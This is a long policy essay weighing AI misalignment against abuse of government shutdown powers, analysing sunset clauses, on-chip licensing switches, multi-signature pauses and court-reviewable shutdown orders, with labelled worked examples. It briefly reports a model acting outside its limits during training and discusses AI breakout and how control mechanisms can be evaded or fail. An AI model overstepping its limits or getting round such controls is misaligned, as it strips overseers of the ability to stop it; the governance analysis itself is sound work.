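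A government that waits is therefore likely to learn more about misalignment than about abuse. Its decision can still be right, but merely counting incidents can mislead it. If no regulator yet has the power in question, the absence of abuse shows very little, so five reports of runaway agents and none of abusive regulators would be weaker evidence for centralizing than they may seem.

The contrast is only partial. Abuse of existing powers can provide early evidence, as the dispute over Anthropic's model may have done, and a legislature can see from the text of a bill whether one official could act alone. Misalignment is only partly testable. Barnett, who supports strong restraint, says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. The September incident happened during training, so some of the evidence arrived only after a model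 had acted outside its limits.

The people with the best evidence may not share it either. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that scientists and private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far a technology should go, which gives them little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. OpenAI disclosed its incidents and let outsiders inspect its systems, but a regulator can't assume every company will, especially if an honest report could lead to a shutdown.

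Weak tests also make waiting less valuable. Suppose that p is 0.5 and a government can wait for a test that raises an alarm 60% of the time if misalignment is the real danger, and 10% of the time if it is not. After an alarm, p rises to 0.86 and the government centralizes. Without one, p falls to 0.31 and it decentralizes. Waiting gives an expected loss of 48.5, compared with 55 for committing now, so the test is worth 6.5 points. If the test detects misalignment only 30% of the time when it is the real danger, its value falls to 2 points, and waiting isn't worthwhile if the delay adds more than 2 points of expected loss.

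## Whether temporary powers end when they should

A government that adopts the bounded measure while it waits for evidence relies on a sunset clause to end the measure on time. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

That difference is large because passing any law is hard. In the United States, repealing a permanent law normally takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the First Congress, argued that a law without an end date would let the president or a single house block its repeal. With a sunset clause, opponents of the power who control the presidency or either house can instead end it by blocking renewal.

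### Forms of expiry

In the simplest sunset clause, the power lapses on a set date and the legislature has to pass a new law to bring it back. Many clauses also require officials or a committee to report before then on whether to renew it. A duty to review without an end date is much weaker, because the law stays in force if nobody acts on the report.

In 2004 the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule for emergencies after terrorist attacks. A simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for two months. Extending them for another two months would require 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After six months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

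### When an end date reduces expected harm

Let a be the probability that the legislature renews the bounded measure if misalignment is the real danger, and b the probability that it renews the measure if abuse of oversight is. If the legislature doesn't renew it, AI development is decentralized. The losses in the invented example are then:

- Misalignment: 85a + 100(1 − a) = 100 − 15a
- Abuse: 25b + 10(1 − b) = 10 + 15b

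If the two dangers are equally likely (p = 0.5), the bounded measure with an end date has an expected loss of 55 − 7.5(a − b). The expected loss is 55 both for decentralizing at once and for keeping the measure forever, so the end date lowers the expected loss only if a is greater than b.

| Chance of renewal if misalignment is the danger (a) | Chance of renewal if abuse is the danger (b) | Expected loss |
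|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 59.5 |

A legislature gains nothing from the clause if it renews the power routinely or decides by coin toss. The last row is worse than having no clause, and could occur if officials who abuse the power use it to win the renewal vote while honest officials lose theirs. The earlier calculation with r covered only whether a power ends when abuse is the danger, but an end date can also fail by removing a power that people still need.

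A temporary bounded measure beats decentralizing at once only if pa is greater than (1 − p)b. At p = 0.2, this means renewal has to be more than four times as likely under misalignment as under abuse. At p = 0.7, the relevant comparison is with a permanent bounded measure. An end date improves on that only if the power is at least 2.3 times as likely to lapse under abuse as under misalignment.

Ackerman's rising thresholds would lower both a and b. Suppose that with simple majorities a = 0.95 and b = 0.8, so the expected loss is 53.9 at p = 0.5. If the higher thresholds cut a to 0.7 and b to 0.2, the loss falls to 51.3. The higher thresholds would help much less if a minority voted against renewal whatever the evidence.

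### Whether legislators learn before they renew

Gersen's case for temporary laws gives a reason to expect a to exceed b, because legislators know more about the danger and about how the law works by the renewal date. He thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, but accepts that they may be easier to pass than permanent ones and may get less scrutiny at renewal. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

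*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a different reason for doubt. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept a return to the permanent policy, not on the temporary policy itself. They may renew a bad power because they find the permanent policy unacceptable, or let a useful power lapse because they can accept going back. On this account, evidence about AI would affect renewal only by changing legislators' view of the permanent policy. A serious AI breakout might make decentralized development look intolerable, which would raise *a*. Evidence that officials had abused a shutdown power would lower *b* only if key legislators thought they could do without the power.

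### What the historical record can show

Historical records mostly show how often legislatures renewed temporary powers. This is not enough to estimate a and b, because a law that was renewed many times may have been needed each time. To learn whether renewal follows the evidence, we would have to know which danger was real at each renewal.

The record does refute the claim that temporary powers never end. Gersen collects examples from several centuries:

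- The Sedition Act of 1798, a controversial early American law, expired in March 1801, the day before a new president took office.
- Every American state's Riot Act except Connecticut's was temporary, and the legislatures let them expire after one to three years.
- Congress renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it lapse.
- Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent.

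Other temporary laws outlasted their original terms. Japan extended or re-enacted temporary laws for its textile industry for twenty years. As a compromise, South Carolina passed a temporary law in 1861 that let the authorities requisition slaves, and it made the power permanent in 1864. Gersen chose his examples to show how varied temporary laws are, so they can't be used to estimate how often such laws are renewed.

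The oldest American sunset clause, the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, is a good example of routine renewal. Alexander Hamilton expected the limit to make Congress regularly reconsider whether to keep an army, and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public. He also thought a conspiracy would be harder to sustain through a series of votes than through one. Congress has funded an army ever since, though the votes may still have given Congress influence over the army's size and activities.

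State sunset laws are closer to an experiment, because only about half the states eventually passed one, the first in 1976. Most of these laws require a periodic review of agencies, which close unless the legislature renews them. In *the economic effects of sunset laws*, Quandt summarises a statistical study that he and T. Jones published in 2025. They found the most consistent gains where the clauses applied to whole agencies, though their size varied a lot between states. Sunsets worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice instead of a habit. But states that write strict sunset laws may differ in other ways from states that don't, and a licensing board is far less able to resist closure than a security agency.

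The main effect of sunset review may be to influence agencies rather than close them. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes it as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's veto credible and gives the legislature influence over an agency's agenda. An agency that survives every review may have changed its behaviour to do so. In the invented example, renewal would then lower the loss under abuse below 25.

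### Counter-terrorism powers

Counterterrorism powers are a closer comparison, because officials hold much of the evidence and legislators fear being blamed if they let a power lapse and an attack follows. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new end dates to the other two and to a related provision from 2004.

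Those three provisions lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress restored them in a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses could not agree on reforms, and Congress did not restore them in the next five years. A saving clause let investigators keep using them in cases that had begun before the lapse. Setting an end date therefore led to a reform and eventually an expiry, but only for the small part of the package that still had an end date.

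British experience is less encouraging. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it with permanent powers. By then, the main paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland had been on ceasefire for several years. Northern Ireland's own legislature passed the Special Powers Act for one year in 1922, renewed it annually until 1928, then extended it for five years and made it permanent in 1933.

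In France, a state of emergency that was supposed to last 12 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015 continued for almost two years. It ended only after Parliament moved several of its powers into ordinary law. Parliament also set an end date for those powers, but removed it in 2021.

None of these cases shows that a sunset clause caused a power to last. Terrorism continued during most of the renewals, and without an end date the powers might have lasted just as long with less debate. The cases do show that powers can outlast an emergency, because a legislature may copy a temporary law into a permanent one before letting it expire. Counting only the expiry of the first law would therefore overstate how often temporary powers end.

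### When the holder of the power renews it

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. In 2025 more than forty national emergencies were in force, most of them as a basis for economic sanctions.

Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that procedure unworkable, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Donald Trump twice vetoed resolutions against his 2019 emergency on the Mexican border, while Joe Biden signed the resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. Under this law, a president who abuses an emergency can renew it himself and veto Congress's attempt to stop him, so b may be close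 to 1. But the forty emergencies still in force aren't necessarily all abuses, since many of the sanctions have wide support.

### Section 702 and its expiry in 2026

The most recent test is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. These included messages exchanged with Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

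The surveillance power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) began as a secret programme after the attacks of September 2001. Congress gave it a legal basis for 180 days in 2007 and enacted Section 702 in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal has included a new end date, and Congress has generally changed the law through these renewals.

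The 2024 renewal restricted some of the agencies' powers and expanded others. It permanently barred the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and it tightened controls on FBI searches. It also let the agencies seek information on the drug trade and demand help from many more kinds of company. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the law now reached a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

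FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein warns that the FBI doesn't track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Pressure from Section 702's end date may have contributed to the fall, but so may court criticism and the FBI's own reforms, and it is impossible to tell from the published counts how much each contributed.

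The condition for a useful clause is harder to meet when renewal widens the power. Suppose renewal raises the bounded measure's loss under abuse from 25 to 40 without making the measure more effective against misalignment. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is then 55 − 7.5a + 15b, so the clause does better than decentralizing at once only if renewal is more than twice as likely under misalignment as under abuse.

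In 2026 Congress failed to agree on another renewal of Section 702. The table combines reports from Michigan Public (2026), Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* and Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
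|---|---|
| 17 April | After five-year and 18-month renewals fail, Congress extends the law to 30 April |
| 29 April | The House votes 235–191 for a renewal to April 2029 |
| 30 April | Congress extends the law to 12 June |
| 5 June | The Senate votes 47–52 against taking up the House bill |
| 11 June | The House rejects another short extension, 198–218 |
| 12 June | The law expires |

Part of the dispute was the old argument over warrants, but AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the final deadlock to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. Pulte had no known national security experience and had used his post at a housing agency to aid dubious fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Democrats refused to extend the law until Trump withdrew him.

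This is some evidence that a sunset clause can work as its supporters hope. The security case for renewal had hardly changed, while the danger of abuse appeared to have grown, and enough legislators changed their votes to end the law. However, Pulte's appointment was public, and abuse that officials managed to hide would have no effect on a renewal vote. Even after earlier disclosures that FBI analysts had improperly searched for information about protesters and political figures, Congress responded by adding safeguards in 2024 rather than letting the power lapse.

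The law's expiry also did not stop the surveillance. In March a court had approved the programme for a year, and Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force last until their own end dates. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

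The nine months make this case weaker evidence. Legislators could vote against renewal knowing that the agencies would lose little at first, so the vote doesn't show that they would have ended the power immediately. An AI control law would have the same gap if it let officials issue a year-long shutdown order the day before their authority expired. The order would still bind the company for almost a year after the end date.

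A week before the expiry, the chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The sunset clause repealed the whole of Title VII, which contained the rules for targeting Americans abroad as well as the disputed power. A broad sunset can therefore remove safeguards together with the powers they restrain.

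By late November, several senior members of both parties wanted to restore the law before the new Congress arrived. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that they included leading Democrats on the intelligence committees. Senator Mark Warner said the only way to renew the law in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill. One candidate was the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected to that plan. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

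Attaching a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass defeats much of the purpose of an end date. Legislators then vote on soldiers' pay and weapons as well as on the power, so the result is weak evidence of whether they think the power is still necessary. In the formula, attaching the renewal reduces the difference between a and b.

### Emergency rule and democratic decline

Emergency powers may damage democracy before they expire, even if they expire on time. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if the chance of erosion were 4% in an ordinary year, it would be 7% in a year with a state of emergency.

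The comparison does not show how much of the difference the emergencies caused. A war or economic collapse may lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. Leaders who already want to escape constraints also have a motive to declare emergencies. Even if the emergencies caused the whole difference, a narrow power over large AI systems might do less damage than broad emergency rule, which often includes limits on assembly or the press. The result is better evidence for keeping a measure's scope narrow than for any particular end date.

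### Protections that lapsed by accident

An end date can also remove a measure that has broad support. Since 2007 the US government had required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks and had checked their staff against a terrorist watch list. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. About 3,200 facilities no longer had to meet the federal standards, which Congress had still not restored two years later.

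The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It expired on 30 September 2025 despite broad support from industry and both parties. Congress revived it in November as part of a bill to reopen the government, but only until the end of January 2026.

In both cases the powers lapsed because the legislature ran out of time or one senator objected, without evidence that the danger had gone. Both lapses are examples of a low *a*. Advocates of strong measures against misalignment have reason to worry about such lapses, because a few weeks could matter a great deal if someone released a dangerous model in that time.

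Whether a power is renewed may depend on whether someone has a strong interest in keeping it, which could explain both these lapses and the British renewals. Security agencies are well placed to push for renewal, while chemical plant inspections had no comparable supporter. If this is right, the more power a measure gives someone, the less likely an end date is to remove it, even though such measures most need one. A handful of cases cannot prove this, and Section 702 is a partial counterexample.

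### Expiry and review in AI laws and proposals

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires regular reviews but stays in force whatever they find. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and must evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission's power to amend parts of the law lasts five years and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has no general end date either. Starting in 2027, a state department is to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

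By the condition above, these provisions are barely hedges, because a and b are both close to 1. That is tolerable for laws that mostly require documentation, testing and disclosure, since such laws give officials little they could use to seize power, but it would be a poor model for a shutdown power. The draft treaty against superintelligence has the same default, with reviews but no end date, and its powers are much stronger.

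End dates can also apply to limits on regulation. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed 99 to 1. The ban would have kept AI development more open for a decade. If misalignment had proved to be the danger in the third year, the ban would have stayed in force for another seven years unless Congress passed a new law to end it sooner.

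A proposed US framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised in June has a shorter kind of expiry. Before releasing new frontier models, developers would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. This protects companies from officials who might stall a product they disfavour, so b is low. But whether the hold on release lasts long enough depends on how many testers the center has, not on how dangerous the model is. If unusual and capable models take longest to test, the hold would tend to end too early for the models that most need it.

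AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, takes another approach, with limits that change as the evidence does. It has no expiry date and sets out four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, until the government has rules that allow training to resume.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research with published results. The government would adjust the shares as it measured AI capabilities.
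3. A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least about nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on the risk each company creates, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The pause is meant to be temporary, but it ends only when the government has built something to replace it, so a slow or hostile government could keep it going by doing nothing. The AI Futures Project suggests going straight to the second or third option if catastrophic capabilities are far enough away.

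Adjusting limits to measured capabilities is better than routine renewal, because the limits tighten when AI becomes more dangerous. But it doesn't do much to distinguish between the two dangers. A highly capable AI is more dangerous if misaligned, and also more useful to an official who wants to abuse it. High measured capability would lead to tight limits in both cases, leaving a and b about equal.

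The risk ceiling comes closer to meeting the condition. A company could move faster if assessors found strong evidence that its systems were safe, so the limits would depend on the danger of misalignment itself. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that this option is more vulnerable to government malice than the others. Minimum computing shares apply equally to every frontier company and are easy to check, whereas risk estimates depend on judgement. Nobody could prove that an assessor had deliberately overstated the risk of a company the government disliked, so the risk ceiling would be the easiest option to keep in force with dishonest evidence.

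None of the four options responds to evidence of abuse. A sunset clause could do so if capability or risk measurements determined how strict the limits were and a separate vote decided whether officials kept the power to impose them. Before the vote, the government would have to publish every order it had issued, with its reasons. The AI Futures Project called its proposals tentative, and on 18 November it followed them with a more concrete one based on reallocating computing power.

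The length of each term would matter as much as the voting rule. A five-year term like the European Commission's could cover all 18 months of the full-speed scenario that Gan analysed without a renewal vote. Ackerman's two-month terms would give the legislature many chances to stop an abusive government, but from the sixth month every extension would need 80% support. Most of the risk in Gan's scenario comes at the end, so Ackerman's rule would make renewal hardest in the months when a lapse would do the most harm.

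## Whether control powers can be built to resist abuse and be undone

A sunset clause ends the legal authority for a control power. It doesn't remove equipment that the government installed under that authority, and it works only if the people who would vote against renewal are still free to do so. A control power is therefore reversible in three separate senses:

- **Legal:** a legislature or court can end the authority.
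- **Technical:** someone can disable or remove the device that enforces it.
- **Political:** the people who would have to end it still can.

Repealing the law behind a control measure may not undo the measure. Suppose Congress requires every advanced AI chip to contain a switch that stops it unless it receives a new licence each month, and later repeals the law. The chips already in data centres will still need licences, and they will stop working after the repeal unless someone issues them a permanent one.

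A location check that runs as software is easy to reverse technically, because the chip's manufacturer could remove it with an update, but it could be hard to reverse legally. If a treaty required the check and any amendment needed the consent of both the United States and China, as in the draft treaty against superintelligence, neither country could lawfully drop the check on its own without leaving the treaty.

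Sfera, a face-recognition payment system on the Moscow metro, shows how a measure can be legally reversible but not politically reversible. Russia's legislature could repeal the rules that permit Sfera, but the system helps police arrest the people most likely to demand repeal. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). People who had joined past protests also reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a new protest.

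Political reversibility matters most, because without it nobody who can use the other two kinds will want to. It is also the hardest to design, because an engineer who builds an unlock code into a chip can't ensure that an opposition will exist to demand its use.

### Switches inside AI chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that report or restrict how the owner uses the chip. Offline licensing is the most forceful version described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A licence is a signed digital message that names one chip and allows it a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts its own operations, and slows down or stops when it has used up the allowance. Each licence has a higher serial number than the last, so the owner can't reuse an old one.

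Whoever issues the licences could cripple a company by ignoring its requests. O'Gara and colleagues accept that monitoring chips could give governments too much control, and cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a hidden way to listen to voice messages. Critics objected that it threatened privacy and had technical weaknesses, and few people used it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose several protections against misuse by governments.

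| Protection | What it prevents | Whom it still trusts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only high-end data-centre chips | Surveillance of ordinary computers | Officials who set the boundary | Cheaper chips become powerful enough to train dangerous models, and officials extend the rules |
| Enforce the rules on the chip without sending data out | Collection of private information | Whoever writes the rules | One bad rule affects every chip |
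| Make chips reject updates unless several countries approve them | One government changing the rules alone | The countries as a group | They collude, or one of them blocks an urgent repair |
| Publish the mechanism's design | Secret reporting functions | Manufacturers to build what they published | The details help attackers, or a factory adds a hidden function |
| Review the rules every year and let courts hear complaints | Outdated or excessive rules | Reviewers and judges | Officials withhold the evidence |

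The requirement for several countries to approve updates is the strongest of these protections, because it does not depend on officials obeying the law. However, it restricts only changes to the rules, so a government that issues licences by itself can still refuse one without updating anything. To prevent that, several parties would have to issue licences jointly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the design of such a system to future research.

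Protection against tampering can make a switch harder to undo. To stop owners from evading the rules, a chip might respond to physical intrusion by deleting its keys, blowing internal fuses or destroying its own circuits. An owner who tried to remove the switch after a repeal would trigger the same response. A milder design from RAND cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, and a new licence can reverse the cut. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years, so most switches would be gone fairly soon after a government stopped requiring them in new chips, though someone would have to keep licensing the old chips in the meantime.

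### The switch may arrive before the safeguard

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. It places off-switches inside chips on the third level, for mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. It rates multiparty control, which would require several parties to sign before a large training run could start, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control or settled who would hold the keys, what would happen if one party did not respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

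If these ratings are right, engineers could finish the switch years before the safeguard. A government under pressure might deploy the switch under its sole control and promise to add the other signatories later. A legislature could prevent this by refusing to authorise the switch until multiparty control works, but it would have no switch in the meantime.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A government that fears a crisis sooner would have to rely on measures that already work, such as inspections, export controls, and orders to cloud companies to cut off a customer. These measures are technically easy to reverse, since a cloud company can restore an account. But they have no built-in limits, such as a mechanism that blocks an order signed by only one official.

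The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead. Ansari also argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, because it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. That standard suits a treaty between rivals who inspect each other, but it offers less protection within a country whose government appoints the inspectors. The same government might also pressure a chip designer to add a secret override that bypasses the other signatories. Ansari considers such backdoors a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

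### A pause that cannot single anyone out

Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to shut down industrial-scale AI hardware that could not be used against a single company. Each device would contain a trusted chip that lets the device run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not shut down one company's machines and leave others running. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepare for more dangerous AI. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin would turn to the scheme only if legal liability for harm proved too weak.

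With this switch alone, the US government could not have acted against Anthropic's model as it did in June 2026. The all-or-nothing rule reduces the danger of abuse because a body that wanted to hurt one company would have to stop everyone, including the banks and armies of its own member states. But the prospect of that disruption would also make the three bodies hesitate in a real emergency caused by misaligned AI, especially if the evidence were weak.

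The scheme still relies on each of the three bodies not to blackmail the others, because any one of them could stop the world's large AI systems by withholding its signature. It also depends on nearly all powerful chips containing the switch. A country with a hidden stock of older or domestically made chips without it could keep working through a pause and gain on its rivals, which would give it a reason to call for one. Because a chip can run for a week after receiving its signatures, Buterin's pause suits a danger that builds up over months but is too slow to stop an AI that is already escaping.

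### Emergency shutdown with a right of appeal

A British proposal from 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach, letting one decision-maker issue targeted orders that can be challenged in court. The Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the backing of 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. According to TechRound, citing Computer Weekly, the Secretary of State could shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would have to install the means to comply and take part in emergency exercises. They would get notice "wherever possible" and could challenge a decision in the High Court.

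The right of challenge means a minister must expect to defend the order before a judge. The design still depends on the minister judging the risk honestly and on the court recognising a pretext. British courts usually give ministers wide latitude on national security, and much of the evidence might be secret. A small company could also run out of money before it won. After an incident, a data centre would need monitoring and mitigation measures before it could reopen, so whoever decided whether these were good enough could prolong the shutdown.

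The amendment did not have the government's approval, and proposals from backbench MPs rarely become law without it. Ministers rejected a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that it would achieve little, so they did not need to decide whether the High Court would have been an adequate check.

### What existing surveillance systems suggest

None of these designs has a record of use, so evidence about how safeguards fail has to come from other systems. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems that states and police forces have used in democracies and autocracies, ranging from a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam to a mass policing platform in Xinjiang. They followed each system from the first idea to its current state and looked for features that helped authoritarian practices. They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences.

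Safeguards often relied on the people they were meant to restrain. Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason when they search its data, but investigators found that many entries were too vague to audit. The Israeli military says that analysts verify the targets recommended by Lavender, a system it used in Gaza. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male. The AI Kill Switch Act would require consultation with the Commerce Department before a shutdown, but this could also become a formality because the Department of Homeland Security would make the final decision.

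Another common feature was combining databases that agencies had collected for different purposes. Sfera, for example, drew on passport and public-service records. A chip register would contain much less personal information, but officials could still combine it with tax, customs or immigration records to put pressure on a company's owners and staff. Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on data sharing between agencies and on how long agencies keep data. Exemptions for security agencies would weaken these limits. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, for example, exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which are the most able to use the data against opponents.

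The study also complicates the case for dividing power. Centralized systems often escaped oversight because an executive directed them, but Flock's network escaped it because responsibility was spread among the company, police forces, businesses and residents' associations. A town can take down its own cameras, but no single body can easily dismantle the network. The bounded measure could have the same weakness if each holder can act alone, as Flock's customers can, because more people could abuse the power and each could blame someone else. Requiring every holder to agree before anyone can act would let each holder restrain the others.

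Amsterdam's fraud detector, SlimmeCheck, is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. They had tested it before full deployment and had data showing that it performed worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues therefore want governments to set minimum performance standards before a pilot begins. A trial of a shutdown power could include a similar condition, such as ending the power if a court finds that an order was baseless. This is only one case, though, and a city welfare department has less reason to defend a failed system than a security agency does.

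The study can't show how often any of these features leads to abuse. It covers six systems, none of them a control measure for AI. It leaves for later research the features that might prevent abuse.

### Whether independent agencies stay independent

An official can restrain the president only if the president can't replace that official. For most of the past century, Congress tried to protect some regulators by allowing the president to fire them only for good cause. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent from 1935. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

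The ruling strikes down only the FTC's protection, but FindLaw notes that its reasoning casts doubt on similar rules at many other commissions. Members of at least eight independent agencies had already sued over their dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. An agency that ordered companies to shut down their models would almost certainly be exercising executive power in this sense.

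Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result by arguing, in a passage quoted by Texas Standard, that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. This is a fair point about agencies that abuse their own powers, since voters can't remove an independent commissioner, but it doesn't help when the president wants the abuse.

Some institutions remain outside the president's control for now. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power. In a separate 5–4 ruling, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in her job while her case continued. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to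 fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that this decision was narrow, because the administration had not given her a chance to argue against her firing. It would be risky to design an AI agency assuming that the central bank's exception will extend to it.

Because the US president can fire department heads, requiring three of them to approve a shutdown may amount to requiring the president's approval. The rule would still have some value, because firing an official who refuses takes time and attracts attention. A federal judge would be a more independent keyholder because federal judges serve for life. Judges already approve search warrants, but they would still depend on the government for most of the evidence. State or foreign governments could also hold keys, although they have their own interests, and a president might not accept a foreign veto over American companies.

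### The cost of each extra signature

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a dangerous AI may have to be stopped within hours, and every added keyholder or appeal takes time. The invented example can show when the objection is right. Suppose n people must all approve a shutdown. Each has a 95% chance of approving a justified order in time and, independently of the others, a 30% chance of approving an abusive one. If misalignment is the real danger, a timely shutdown gives a loss of 70 and a late one a loss of 100. If abuse is the real danger, an abusive shutdown gives a loss of 60, and blocking it gives a loss of 10. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is:

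- 0.5 × (100 − 30 × 0.95ⁿ) + 0.5 × (10 + 50 × 0.3ⁿ) = 55 − 15 × 0.95ⁿ + 25 × 0.3ⁿ

If one person can replace any keyholder who refuses to sign, requiring more keyholders adds delay but leaves the chance that an abusive order succeeds at 30%.

| Keyholders | Justified order succeeds in time | Abusive order succeeds if keyholders are independent | Expected loss if they are independent | Expected loss if one person controls them all |
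|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 86% | 3% | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 81% | 1% | 43.0 | 50.3 |

If the keyholders are independent, adding a second brings most of the benefit, a third adds a little, and a fourth does slightly more harm than good. If one person controls them all, even a second keyholder makes things worse. A second keyholder also makes things worse when time is very short and misalignment is much more likely than abuse of power. For example, if each keyholder has only a 70% chance of approving in time and p is 0.8, the expected loss is 68.2 with one keyholder and 71.1 with two.

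Some safeguards do not slow a shutdown, however. A court challenge after the event, as in the British amendment, adds no delay. Preparation can also save more time than getting a signature takes. Clear legal authority and regular drills would shorten the existing delays in cutting the power to an escaped AI, no matter how many people had to sign.

When AI needs signatures to keep running, as in Buterin's scheme, rather than to be ordered to stop, one refusal is enough to shut it down. Adding keyholders therefore makes a shutdown easier, including a wrongful one. If each of three bodies had an independent 30% chance of withholding its signature for a bad reason, at least one would do so 66% of the time. Buterin's scheme relies on a worldwide pause being so disruptive that keyholders would rarely refuse for bad reasons.

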